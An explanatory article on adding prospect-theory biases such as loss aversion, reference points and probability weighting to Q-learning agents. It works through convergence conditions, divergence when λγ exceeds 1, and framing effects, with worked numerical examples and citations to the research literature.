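# Loss aversion and other human decision biases in reinforcement-learning agents

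## Prospect theory and reinforcement learning: the ideas needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from reward by trial and error. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, and an ordinary agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward. For this agent, a loss of ten points exactly cancels a gain of ten. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes how people often choose differently. They weigh losses more than equal gains, judge outcomes as good or bad relative to some starting level, and give unlikely events more weight than their probability warrants. Researchers have since built these features into learning agents, some to imitate human choices and others in the hope of better learning.

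An agent is unbiased if it maximises expected total reward without distorting rewards or probabilities, and biased if its design includes at least one feature of prospect theory.

### How an agent learns

At each step the agent is in some state, such as the position in a board game or the shares in a portfolio. It takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and moves to a new state. If the probabilities of each reward and new state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

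The return is the total reward over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by two steps adds 8.1 to the return.

The agent cannot see the return in advance, so it keeps a value estimate for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). The true values under the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

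Q(s, a) = average of [ reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state) ]

The Bellman equation defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This lets an agent learn about long-term rewards one step at a time, because the next state's value already includes the rewards that come after it.

A beginner's estimates do not satisfy the equation, and Q-learning corrects them by the size of the mismatch. After each step the agent computes the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value it had expected. It then moves the old estimate part of the way:

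new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + learning rate × prediction error

Suppose an agent values moving right at 10. It moves right, receives a reward of −2, and arrives in a state whose best action it values at 15. With γ = 0.9, this step gives a new estimate of −2 + 0.9 × 15 = 11.5 for the move. The prediction error is 11.5 − 10 = 1.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the agent raises its estimate from 10 to 10.15.

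The reward here was a loss, but the prediction error was positive because the step went better than the agent expected. A designer who wants a loss-averse agent has to decide whether "loss" means a negative reward or a negative prediction error, and the two choices lead to quite different agents.

Q-learning converges because of the discount factor γ. Suppose the worst entry in a table of estimated values is off by 100, and we recompute every entry from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Doing the same to a table of the true values leaves it unchanged, because the true values satisfy the equation. The rewards are the same in both calculations, so the new errors come only from the differences in next-state values, multiplied by γ. Those differences were at most 100, and neither averaging nor picking the best action can increase that maximum. With γ = 0.9, the worst error is therefore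 at most 90 after one round, at most 81 after two, and below 10 after 22. An operation that brings any two inputs closer together by a fixed factor is called a contraction. A contraction has exactly one input that it leaves unchanged, which here is the table of true values.

A single Q-learning update is a small, noisy piece of such a round, because it uses one step of experience to change one entry by a fraction of the error. The noise averages out if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. Cruder settings can still come close to the exact values. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) ran a Q-learning agent for 500,000 runs in a one-dimensional world where falling to zero ends the run. The agent had no model of its world, kept its learning rate at 0.01, and acted at random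 half the time. Its estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in one version of the task and 1.00 in another, which shows that the estimates rose and fell with the exact values but not that they were the right size.

### What prospect theory adds

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory assigns value to gains and losses instead of final wealth, and replaces probabilities with decision weights. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) revised the weights to handle gambles with any number of outcomes. The revised version is called cumulative prospect theory (CPT). *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) gives the usual formulas and parameter values.

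The value function needs a reference point, x₀, the level above which an outcome counts as a gain and below which it counts as a loss:

v(x) = (x − x₀)^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (x₀ − x)^0.88 for losses

The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is 2.25, which means a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. At λ = 1 there is no loss aversion. The exponent 0.88 makes each further dollar matter a little less, so the curve flattens in both directions away from the reference point.

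The value of a sum of money depends on the reference point. Someone who receives $50 values it at about +31 if they expected nothing, but at about −70 if they expected $100. A description that shifts the reference point can therefore change a person's choice even when the outcomes are the same. This is called a framing effect.

Probability weighting replaces a true probability p with a distorted one:

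w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses

A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%, and a 99% chance gets about 91%.

Suppose a coin toss pays $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails, with a reference point of zero. Its expected value is +$25, so an unbiased agent accepts. Under prospect theory, the gain has a value of 150^0.88 = 82.2 and the loss a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5. A 50% chance has a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so the gamble has a value of 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −24.2. Refusing has a value of zero, so a person whose choices fit the formula refuses unless the prize is at least about $274.

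The same person eagerly buys lottery tickets. A 1% chance of $5,000 has an expected value of $50, but by these formulas it is as good as a sure $186. A 1% risk of losing $5,000 is as bad as a sure loss of $128, so the person would also pay well over the expected loss of $50 for insurance. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that this overweighting of small chances partly explains the appeal of both gambling and insurance.

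When a gamble has several possible gains, CPT distorts the probability of doing at least as well as each one. Suppose a gamble pays $50 with probability 0.1, $10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. The weight on the $50 is w(0.1) = 0.186, and the weight on the $10 is w(0.4) − w(0.1) = 0.184. The $50 therefore gets about as much weight as the $10, which is three times as likely. CPT treats losses the same way, starting from the worst one. This cumulative weighting fixes a flaw in the simpler scheme, which allowed a person to prefer a gamble that was plainly worse than another.

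### How loss-averse people are

Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 came from the choices of 25 graduate students. Much larger pools of evidence now exist, but they give different estimates. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Few features of study design were associated with substantially different estimates. Smaller pooled analyses had produced lower estimates. A Healthcare Economist blog post, *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), lists 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, and 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, from 33 studies of brand choice.

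The sharpest challenge to loss aversion comes from Eldad Yechiam and Dana Zeif (2025), who re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data using only lotteries whose gains and losses were equal in size and came in no particular order. According to *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), they found a λ of 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion.

The size of the gains and losses matters so much because many experiments offer gains up to $40 but losses only up to $20. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, suspected that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen. If so, a $10 loss ranks halfway up the losses, as a $20 gain does among the gains, and the experimenter will measure a λ of about 2 whatever the person's attitude to losing money. To test this, Walasek and Stewart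 changed the ranges and had participants accept or reject 50–50 lotteries, online for hypothetical money and then in a laboratory for a tenth of the stated stakes. The median λ changed as follows.

| Gains up to | Losses up to | Online | Online, repeated | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 | $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | not run |
| $40 | $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
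| $20 | $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

A general reluctance to gamble cannot explain the pattern, because their model estimated that tendency separately. The theory's prediction failed in one condition, with losses up to $60 and gains up to $20, where it predicted a λ below 1 but the median was 1.01. A little loss aversion also remained in the laboratory when the ranges were equal. *Losing My Loss Aversion* (Rakow, Cheung and Restelli, 2020) found the same reversal. About three-quarters of participants were loss-averse when gains had the wide range, and most showed the opposite tendency when losses did.

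Estimates of loss aversion also depend on who takes part. Wang, Camerer and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys on representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real money at stake. Around half would accept gambles that contained a loss and had a negative expected value. Earlier work, mostly on students, had put the loss-averse share at 70–90%. Loss aversion was also more common among people of high cognitive ability, which is some evidence against the idea that it is a simple mistake.

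Loss aversion thus appears often in common experimental designs but is much weaker as a fixed trait that each person carries from task to task. An agent with λ = 2.25 written into its code has such a fixed trait, at a strength above the whole interval that Brown and colleagues report. The value 2.25 is a convention, and an experiment that works only at that value deserves some suspicion.

### Where a bias can enter an agent

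A bias can enter Q-learning and related algorithms in five places. The earlier step, with a reward of −2, a next-state value of 15 and an old estimate of 10, shows how much the place matters. Each case uses λ = 2.25 and, for simplicity, straight lines for gains and losses instead of curves.

1. The reward. The agent reads −2 as −4.5. The step now looks worth 9 instead of 11.5, the prediction error turns from +1.5 to −1, and the estimate falls to 9.9.
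2. The value passed back from later states. The 15 is positive, so nothing changes here. Had it been −15, the discounted −13.5 would have become −30.4, and that inflated figure would have fed into the estimates of earlier states.
3. The prediction error. The agent gives bad surprises a larger learning rate than good ones. This surprise was good, so the estimate rises to 10.15 as usual, even though the step cost something. After a surprise of −1.5 it would have fallen by 0.34 instead of 0.15.
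4. The return as a whole. No single step changes. The agent adds up the run and applies the value function, and perhaps the probability weights, to the total. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, take this route, on which the Bellman equation no longer holds.
5. The choice rule. The agent learns the ordinary 10.15 and distorts its estimates only when it compares actions. Waldner and colleagues put the bias there.

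The contraction argument relied on the rewards cancelling and the next-state values being multiplied by γ, so a designer who changes either of the first two places has to check whether it still holds.

Designers also differ in what they want from the bias. Waldner and colleagues use biased agents to stand in for humans who play games against unbiased agents. A good stand-in predicts real people's choices, on data it was not fitted to, better than an unbiased agent with as many adjustable parameters. It does not need to earn a high reward, and one that earns far more than people do is probably a poor stand-in. Other designers hope the bias will make an agent learn faster or avoid disasters. Their agent has to earn more undistorted reward than an unbiased agent tuned with equal care. A higher score on the distorted scale would be weak evidence of a benefit, since only the biased agent was trained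 on that scale.

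## Multiplying losses in the reward and in the value of later states

The simplest loss-averse agent is an ordinary Q-learning agent with one extra step. When a reward r arrives, the agent multiplies it by λ if it is negative and leaves it alone otherwise:

biased reward = r, if r is zero or more

biased reward = λ × r, if r is negative

*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) gives a trading agent exactly this rule. It keeps only loss aversion from prospect theory, so value is linear in gains and in losses, probabilities are not distorted, and the reference point is a reward of zero.

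The agent applies the loss multiplier to each reward before averaging. If an action gives a reward of +10 or −6 with equal probability, its average is +2, so a loss multiplier applied to the average would not change it.

### Why the agent still converges

Biased rewards cancel in the contraction argument just as the original ones did, so the worst error still shrinks by the factor γ in every round. This only requires the biased rewards to be bounded, and they are. If the original rewards lie between −100 and 100, the biased ones at λ = 2.25 lie between −225 and 100. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) point out more generally, in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, that the standard convergence results still hold under any bounded transformation of the reward.

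As before, the agent must also keep exploring and lower its learning rate at a suitable pace. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), in a world with finitely many states and actions, the learning rates for each state and action must add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite, as with the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The infinite sum lets an estimate move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. The fixed learning rate of 0.1 in He's trading experiments fails the second condition, so the estimates keep fluctuating around their targets.

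He proves convergence for the loss-averse agent but adds a condition about deterministic transitions, which the general theorem does not need. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a proof of the general Q-learning convergence theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zhang's version assumes a fixed exploration policy that keeps reaching every state and action, and a particular family of shrinking learning rates. It does not restrict how the reward depends on the state and action, so it also covers a reward with multiplied losses.

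### What the agent converges to

The agent ends up with the best policy for a different problem. He writes the biased reward as

biased reward = r + (λ − 1) × (r if it is negative, otherwise 0)

Over a run, the agent therefore maximises the original return minus an extra penalty on losses. At λ = 2.25, this penalty is 1.25 for every point lost, on top of the lost point itself. The penalty is not counted when the agent is scored on the original rewards.

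In some environments, multiplying negative rewards by λ does not affect the agent's choices. If no reward is ever negative, the multiplier never applies. If no reward is ever positive, every value is multiplied by the same λ, so the ranking of actions stays the same. A common test of this second kind is a maze in which each step gives a reward of −1. If the loss-averse and unbiased agents both start with all estimates at zero and draw the same random numbers, each of the loss-averse agent's estimates is 2.25 times the unbiased agent's throughout training, and the two make identical moves. The moves would be identical at any λ, but adding a positive reward at the exit or shifting the zero point would change that.

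In other environments, the extra weight on losses changes the policy even when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose an action gives a reward of −5 now and 8 on the next step. With γ = 0.9 it is worth −5 + 7.2 = 2.2, so an unbiased agent prefers it to doing nothing. With λ = 2.25 it is worth −11.25 + 7.2 = −4.05, so the loss-averse agent turns down a guaranteed net gain. If the environment gave the net reward in a single step, both agents would take the action, because no reward would be negative. The loss-averse agent treats every negative reward as a loss, even when it is an early step in a plan with a positive total return.

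### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step, forever. The safe action pays 1. The risky action pays +10 or −6 with equal odds, a mean of 2, so the unbiased agent always takes the risk. For the loss-averse agent the risky action is worth

(10 − 6λ) / 2 = 5 − 3λ

per step. This equals the safe payment of 1 when λ = 4/3, and there the choice flips. At λ = 2.25 the risky action looks worth −1.75, so the agent plays safe and gives up 1 point per step on average. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent's return is therefore 10, where it could have averaged 20.

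| λ | Apparent worth of the risky action per step | Choice | Average return in original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | risky | 20 |
| 1.31 | 1.07 | risky | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | safe | 10 |
| 1.955 | −0.87 | safe | 10 |
| 2.25 | −1.75 | safe | 10 |

Two of the rows use pooled estimates of λ for people: 1.31 from studies of financial lotteries and 1.955 from Brown and colleagues. The agent acts differently under the two estimates. Its performance drops all at once between λ = 1.31 and λ = 1.5, because the policy changes only when two actions swap places in the agent's ranking. Raising λ from 1 to 1.31 has no effect on performance, and neither does raising it from 1.5 to 2.25.

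Whether the agent is wrong to play safe depends on whether someone minds the swings in reward. Over ten steps, the risky action ends in a net loss 17% of the time, which could be reason enough to avoid it. Over a hundred steps, it does so only 0.6% of the time. The loss-averse agent avoids the risky action in both cases because it applies an extra penalty to each −6 separately, however many gains surround it.

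### When a biased agent can do better

The unbiased optimum is the highest average return that any policy can earn. A biased agent also ends training with a policy, so it cannot earn more than the optimum on the original rewards. This argument does not depend on λ, so it applies to every other bias, wherever the designer puts it.

It assumes that learning is complete, that the original reward measures what the designer wants, and that the environment responds the same way to any agent. A bias can help only when at least one of these assumptions is false.

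Loss aversion can help or hurt an agent that has little time to learn. Suppose an agent tries a gamble ten times and then sticks with whichever action looks better. If the gamble pays +10 or −9, its mean is 0.5, so the safe payment of 1 is better. An unbiased agent still settles on the gamble if it wins six or more times, which happens 38% of the time. At λ = 2.25 it takes eight wins, and the agent makes this mistake only 5% of the time. With the earlier gamble of +10 or −6, the risk is worth taking, but after ten tries the unbiased agent wrongly plays safe 38% of the time and the loss-averse agent 83% of the time. With little data, the multiplier therefore acts like a prior belief that gambles are worse than they look, which helps in environments where most of them are.

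Multiplying losses does not protect an agent from a large loss it has not yet experienced. If a gamble loses 150 points one time in a hundred, an agent that tries it a hundred times has a 37% chance of never seeing the loss, in which case there is no loss to multiply.

Research on reward design supports giving a limited agent a reward that differs from the designer's own goals. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, start from the finding that this can benefit the designer, and their method adjusts the reward while the agent learns. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) adds that in many complex tasks the agent will never find the optimal policy, so a reward that changes the optimal policy may still produce better behaviour. This work shows that a distorted reward can help, but it is weak support for loss aversion in particular.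 Its altered rewards are tuned to the agent and the task, and improvement is measured by the designer's own score, whereas a λ of 2.25 taken from a study of 25 graduate students has not been tuned in this way.

Loss aversion can also help or hurt an agent that explores poorly. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and all estimates start at zero. Its first action gives a reward of 2 and then a reward of −1.5 on the following step, for a discounted total of 0.65. Because that is above zero, the unbiased agent repeats the action forever and never tries the alternative. The loss-averse agent's estimate for the same action falls to −1.04, so it switches. Switching helps if the alternative gives a reward of 5, but if it gives 0.3, the agent has left the better action and will stay with the worse one. An unbiased agent that picks a random action one time in ten would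 find the better action in both cases, so it is a fairer comparison for a loss-averse agent than one that never explores.

The reward itself may also be wrong. If the −6 covers only the repair bill after a crash, and the true cost to the owner, including lost time, is 13.5, then a λ of 2.25 happens to correct the error exactly. With the true costs, the safe policy earns a return of 10 and the risky one −17.5, but under the written reward the risky policy scores 10 points higher. An experimenter who measures only the written reward would therefore miss the benefit of the multiplier. The designer could have written −13.5 to begin with, so the multiplier is useful mainly to someone who suspects that the losses are understated but does not know by how much.

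*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same suspicion more directly. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. When the agent meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, it plans cautiously because the reward may be a poor guide there, whereas a loss multiplier applies the same caution everywhere. The results suggest that planning cautiously in new situations can reduce harmful side effects.

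The last assumption can fail when the environment contains other agents. If a trading partner notices that an agent rejects any deal that includes a loss, the partner may start to offer it better deals than it would offer an agent known to accept anything. The bias then changes the environment as well as the agent, so the optimum that the unbiased agent was aiming at is no longer an upper limit on the biased agent's return.

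### Multiplying the later value too

A designer might reasonably object that a loss-averse agent should dislike bad prospects as well as bad rewards. The natural change is to add the reward and the discounted value of the next state, and then multiply the whole sum by λ if it is negative:

new estimate = λ × (reward + γ × value of the best next action), if the sum is negative

The multiplier now also applies to the value estimates, so it no longer cancels out when two estimates are compared. If two estimates of the next state's value are −100 and −101, discounting by 0.9 narrows the gap from 1 to 0.9, but multiplying by 2.25 then widens it to 2.025. Errors can therefore roughly double in each round instead of shrinking.

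van Hasselt and colleagues give the condition that rules this out. If a function never stretches the gap between two inputs by more than some factor, that factor is its Lipschitz constant, which for a smooth curve is its steepest slope. Two functions applied one after the other can stretch a gap by at most the product of their constants. Here the constants are γ for the discounting and λ for the multiplier, so the update is a contraction as long as λγ is below 1. At λ = 2.25 this requires a γ below 0.44. At a more usual γ of 0.9 it requires a λ below 1.11, which is hardly loss aversion at all.

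Beyond the limit the estimates can run away. Take a world with one state and one action, where every step has a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9 the true value is −10. Multiplying only the rewards gives −22.5, a larger number but a stable one. Multiplying the sum, and starting from zero, gives

- round 1: 2.25 × (−1 + 0) = −2.25
- round 2: 2.25 × (−1 − 2.03) = −6.8
- round 3: 2.25 × (−1 − 6.13) = −16.0
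- round 4: 2.25 × (−1 − 14.4) = −34.7

and so on without limit, roughly doubling each time. A smaller learning rate slows the fall and does not stop it. A better starting estimate does not help either, because the equation has no solution. If the sum is negative, the equation gives a value of +2.2, which would make the sum positive. If the sum is positive, it gives −10, which would make the sum negative. There is no number for the estimates to settle on.

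The estimates can diverge in this way when λγ is above 1, but they do not always do so. If all rewards are positive, the multiplier is never applied. If the agent in the example could quit at any time for a reward of zero, the best next action would always be worth zero, and the value of carrying on would stay at −2.25. The estimates diverge when the agent cannot escape a stretch of losses, even with its best actions.

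Keeping λγ below 1 restores convergence, but the agent still gives distant losses much more weight than distant gains. With γ = 0.4 and λ = 2.25, it discounts a gain by a factor of 0.4 per step and a loss by 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9, because it multiplies the loss by λ again at every step. It therefore values losing 1 point per step forever at −22.5, while the true value is −1.67.

The values diverge partly because the loss function is linear. Tversky and Kahneman's curve, with its exponent of 0.88, flattens as losses grow, which keeps the values finite. In the environment with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, the value under this curve settles at about −406, which is still about 40 times the true value.

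Van Hasselt and colleagues propose a gentler way to bend the value of later states, replacing γ × v with (v + 1)^γ − 1 for positive values and with its mirror image for negative ones. The slope never exceeds γ, so the update remains a contraction, but the agent becomes cautious about gains. With γ = 0.5, a certain move to a state worth 1 has a value of 0.41, while a 10% chance of a state worth 20 has a value of 0.36. The agent therefore prefers the certain state, even though the gamble is worth twice as much on average. The curve is S-shaped, as in prospect theory, but it treats gains and losses symmetrically, so the agent seeks risk among losses without being loss averse.

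A similar problem arises in some economic models, where a person's total utility today combines today's consumption, the gain or loss on today's investments, and the total utility from tomorrow on. Guo and He (2021) proved in *Recursive Utility with Investment Gains and Losses* that, under a condition on growth, exactly one value satisfies this definition if the utility of gains and losses is never negative. If it can be negative, there may be no such value or several, even when the market has a single state. Many published applications use negative gain-loss utility, and Guo and He recommend caution with the model. Their equations differ from Q-learning's and do not involve λγ, but the problem has the same cause, a loss term inside a quantity that is defined by its own future value.

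### An S-shaped curve on the perceived future reward

What does Q-learning do when the designer ignores the slope condition but prevents the estimates from running away? Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, work this out for an agent that sees its future reward through a distorting curve u. Its update moves the old estimate towards

reward + γ × u(estimated value of the next action, plus a little noise)

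The immediate reward is not distorted. The curve u is smooth, always increasing and S-shaped, steep around a reference point in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The noise represents imperfect perception and smooths the equations enough for the proofs to work.

The estimates stay in bounds because the set-up assumes that all rewards are non-negative and that u never exceeds K, the largest possible return, which is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. For example, if rewards lie between 2 and 5 and γ is 0.5, then K is 10, and estimates that start between 2 and 10 stay there. The spiral of losses cannot occur because no rewards are negative.

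Borkar and Chandak describe the curve as accentuating gains and under-representing losses, which is the reverse of loss aversion. The logistic function they use in their simulations is symmetric about its midpoint, so equal increases and decreases from there change the perceived value by equal amounts. Their results therefore concern prospect theory's S-shaped curve and do not show what a λ above 1 would do.

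Their method is to replace the jumpy learning process by a smooth one. As the learning rate shrinks, the noise in single steps averages out, and the estimates follow the path of a differential equation:

speed of change of each estimate = (average target for that estimate) − (the estimate itself)

The estimates stop changing at an equilibrium, where every estimate equals its average target. Ordinary Q-learning has one equilibrium, the table of true values, and the estimates approach it from every starting point.

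With a steep u there can be several equilibria, and the estimates might circle forever instead of settling at one. Borkar and Chandak rule this out for typical starting points (an open, dense set of them) using the fact that u always increases. Raising one estimate therefore never lowers the targets of the others, so two paths never cross if one table starts above the other in every entry. Mathematicians had already proved that in systems with this property, paths from typical starting points end at an equilibrium. There is also a highest and a lowest equilibrium. Paths that start above the highest come down to it, and paths that start below the lowest rise to it.

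The number of equilibria depends on the slope of u. If the slope stays below 1/γ everywhere, the update is a contraction and has one equilibrium. This is the λγ condition again, since the slope of a loss multiplier is λ. If the slope exceeds 1/γ in the middle, there can be two stable equilibria, one on the flat upper part of the curve and one on the flat lower part. Any equilibrium that lies wholly in the steep part is unstable, so the estimates move away from it after a small disturbance.

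A one-state example shows how two stable answers arise. Let every step give a reward of 2, let γ be 0.8, and let u jump from almost 0 to almost 10 as its input passes 5. The true value is 10. An estimate above 5 produces a target of about 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 and moves to about 10. An estimate below 5 produces a target of about 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 and moves to about 2. An agent that starts at 4 therefore converges to about 2, and more experience will not correct it, because each new target is also about 2. With the simple reward multiplier, the starting estimate does not affect the final one.

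Borkar and Chandak then simulated the scheme on randomly generated problems with 2 to 100 states and as many actions, and with discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99. The agent took a non-greedy action 5% of the time. Every run that met their conditions converged to the same point as the differential equation did from the same starting point. The learning rates and the amount of exploration changed the speed of convergence but had no visible effect on the equilibria. In a problem with 20 states, 20 actions and rewards from 2 to 5, a gentle curve with γ = 0.2 gave one equilibrium, and a steep one with γ = 0.6 gave two. Moderately steep curves often gave only one, so the slope condition is stricter than it needs to be in practice.

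Stable equilibria between the highest and the lowest were possible but rare, and none appeared in the random problems. To show that they exist, Borkar and Chandak built a problem by hand with four states, two actions, rewards all close to 2 and an almost vertical curve. It had four stable equilibria, and the estimates reached the two middle ones only when they started close by. The values from classical Q-learning lay nearer to the highest equilibrium than to the lowest.

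They also tried the curve on the reward and the value of later states together, the same placement that made the loss multiplier diverge. The bounds on u held and the scheme converged. With identical settings, the highest equilibrium was higher than before and the lowest was lower. Two equilibria appeared when the curve was very steep and γ was above about 0.7.

Borkar and Chandak report the estimates but not the reward the agents earned, so their simulations don't show whether the bias makes an agent act worse. The shape of the curve gives some reason to expect that it does. On either flat end, u gives almost the same output for two next states with very different values. Suppose one action gives a reward of 3 and leads to a state worth 6, and another gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 9. With γ = 0.8, the second is better, by 9.2 to 7.8. If u turns both 6 and 9 into roughly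 10, the first looks better, by 11 to 10. An agent at the highest equilibrium of a very steep curve can therefore have estimates close to the true ones and still choose its actions almost entirely by their immediate reward.

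## Reference points and framing

The loss-averse agent of the previous section treats any reward below zero as a loss, but zero is often an arbitrary threshold. An engineer can reward a delivery robot with 1 for a delivery and 0 for a miss, or with 0 for a delivery and −1 for a miss. If the task never ends, an unbiased agent has the same best policy under both schemes, but a loss-averse agent may not.

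### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a task never ends and its designer adds a constant c to every reward. Every return then rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and c = 5, every entry in the table of values rises by 50 whatever the agent does, so the ranking of actions and the best policy stay the same.

The argument fails if runs can differ in length. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ) to the return of a run of T steps. This amount depends on T, so the agent can gain by making runs longer or shorter. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. If we add 1 to every reward, all rewards are zero and wandering forever is as good as going straight to the goal.

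A positive average reward per step can spoil training when the agent chooses how many steps to take. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender system to choose a path of up to ten items that leads a user towards a target item. Each extra item increased the reward on average, and within a few hundred training steps the system was producing nearly identical paths of maximum length for everyone. Hou and colleagues deliberately changed the task by subtracting the average reward per step, so that a longer path gained nothing by its length alone. On film data, the paths then raised the log-probability of the user accepting the target by 2.85, against 1.24 without the subtraction, but users accepted fewer of the items along the way, 85% against 97%.

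The shift also needs care when steps differ in duration. *ReBound* (2026) trains a driving agent that treats the whole recovery after a collision as one long step. The method subtracts more for longer steps to keep the shift constant. With γ = 0.9, it subtracts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 times as much for a recovery of three time steps as for a single time step.

### One gamble, several reference points

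With a reference point other than zero, the loss-averse agent subtracts the reference from each reward and multiplies the result by λ if it is negative. Adding 6 to every reward and keeping the reference at 0 has the same effect as lowering the reference to −6. The earlier choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of +10 or −6 shows how much the reference point matters. At λ = 2.25, the two actions have the following values.

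| Reference point | Sure 1 | +10 or −6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 7 | 8 | gamble |
| −4.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | either |
| 0 | 1 | −1.75 | safe |
| 1 | 0 | −3.375 | safe |
| 6.4 | −12.15 | −12.15 | either |
| 10 | −20.25 | −18 | gamble |

The agent plays safe for any reference between −4.4 and 6.4 and gambles otherwise, while an unbiased agent always gambles. The designer can produce either choice without changing λ. For example, we could first give the agent 10 points and then describe its options as a certain loss of 9 or a coin toss that loses either 16 or nothing. The final amounts are the same as before, but the agent now gambles if it takes the 10 points as its reference, which is a framing effect.

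The safe action has its largest advantage when the reference is 1, the safe payment, because only the gamble can then lead to a loss. Similarly, Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, list presenting the safe option as the status quo among six features of experiments that make people more likely to make loss-averse choices.

When the value function is a straight line on each side of the reference, loss aversion matters only if the reference lies strictly inside the range of rewards that the task can produce. Otherwise the rewards are all gains or all losses, and λ changes no choice, as in the previous section. In an unending task, the reference then changes no choice either, because it is only a constant subtracted from every reward. A designer who adds 100 to every reward to avoid negative numbers therefore switches loss aversion off,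 whatever the value of λ. A reference inside the range does not always change a choice, though. At a reference of −5, the agent in the table still gambles.

Tversky and Kahneman's curve bends everywhere, so it can change an agent's choices even when no loss is possible. With an exponent of 0.88 and a reference point of 0, a sure 4.8 has a value of 3.98, and an even chance of 10 or nothing has a value of 3.79. The agent therefore takes the sure 4.8, although the gamble has a higher expected reward of 5.

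### Slicing time

The period over which an agent adds up its results is also a frame. Suppose it wins 10 and then loses 6. If it values each step separately and weights losses by 2.25, it gets 10 − 2.25 × 6 = −3.5. If it adds the steps first, it gets a gain of 4.

The stepwise agent receives the extra penalty of λ − 1 for every point lost. If we ignore discounting, its total penalty over a run is (λ − 1) times the sum of all falls in its running total, including those later recovered. An investment that drops by 10 and recovers ends where it began, but the agent values the round trip at −12.5 and ten such trips at −125.

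Combining neighbouring steps can cancel part of a fall against a rise but cannot create a new fall, so longer slices never increase the penalty. Suppose the agent must commit to the gamble or the safe action for a block of steps, and applies loss aversion only to the block's total.

| Steps in the block | Value of gambling | Value of playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
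| 4 | 3.63 | 4 |
| 5 | 6.09 | 5 |
| 10 | 16.09 | 10 |

The choice flips at five steps, although λ, the gamble and the reference of zero are the same in every row.

Economists call this pattern in human investors myopic loss aversion. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler (1995) used it to explain why shares have historically earned so much more than bonds. Shares fall more often over short periods than over long ones, so a loss-averse person who checks a portfolio frequently sees many losses and demands a high return to hold shares. Using the usual prospect-theory parameters, Benartzi and Thaler found that the historical gap was consistent with investors evaluating their portfolios about once a year.

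A trading agent that receives its profit or loss as a reward every day resembles an investor who checks their portfolio every day. The interval between rewards partly determines how much risk a loss-averse agent takes, but it matters little for an unbiased one. To judge its results over a longer period, the agent must remember its accumulated profit or loss.

### Reference points that move

People get used to things, and a designer can let an agent's reference point do something similar. The simplest rule is a running average of past rewards:

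new reference = old reference + w × (reward − old reference)

The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the reference moves. The reference can also be a learned expectation, such as the agent's estimate of an action's usual reward, or another agent's payoff. Waldner and colleagues compare several reference-point rules for Q-learning agents in two-player games.

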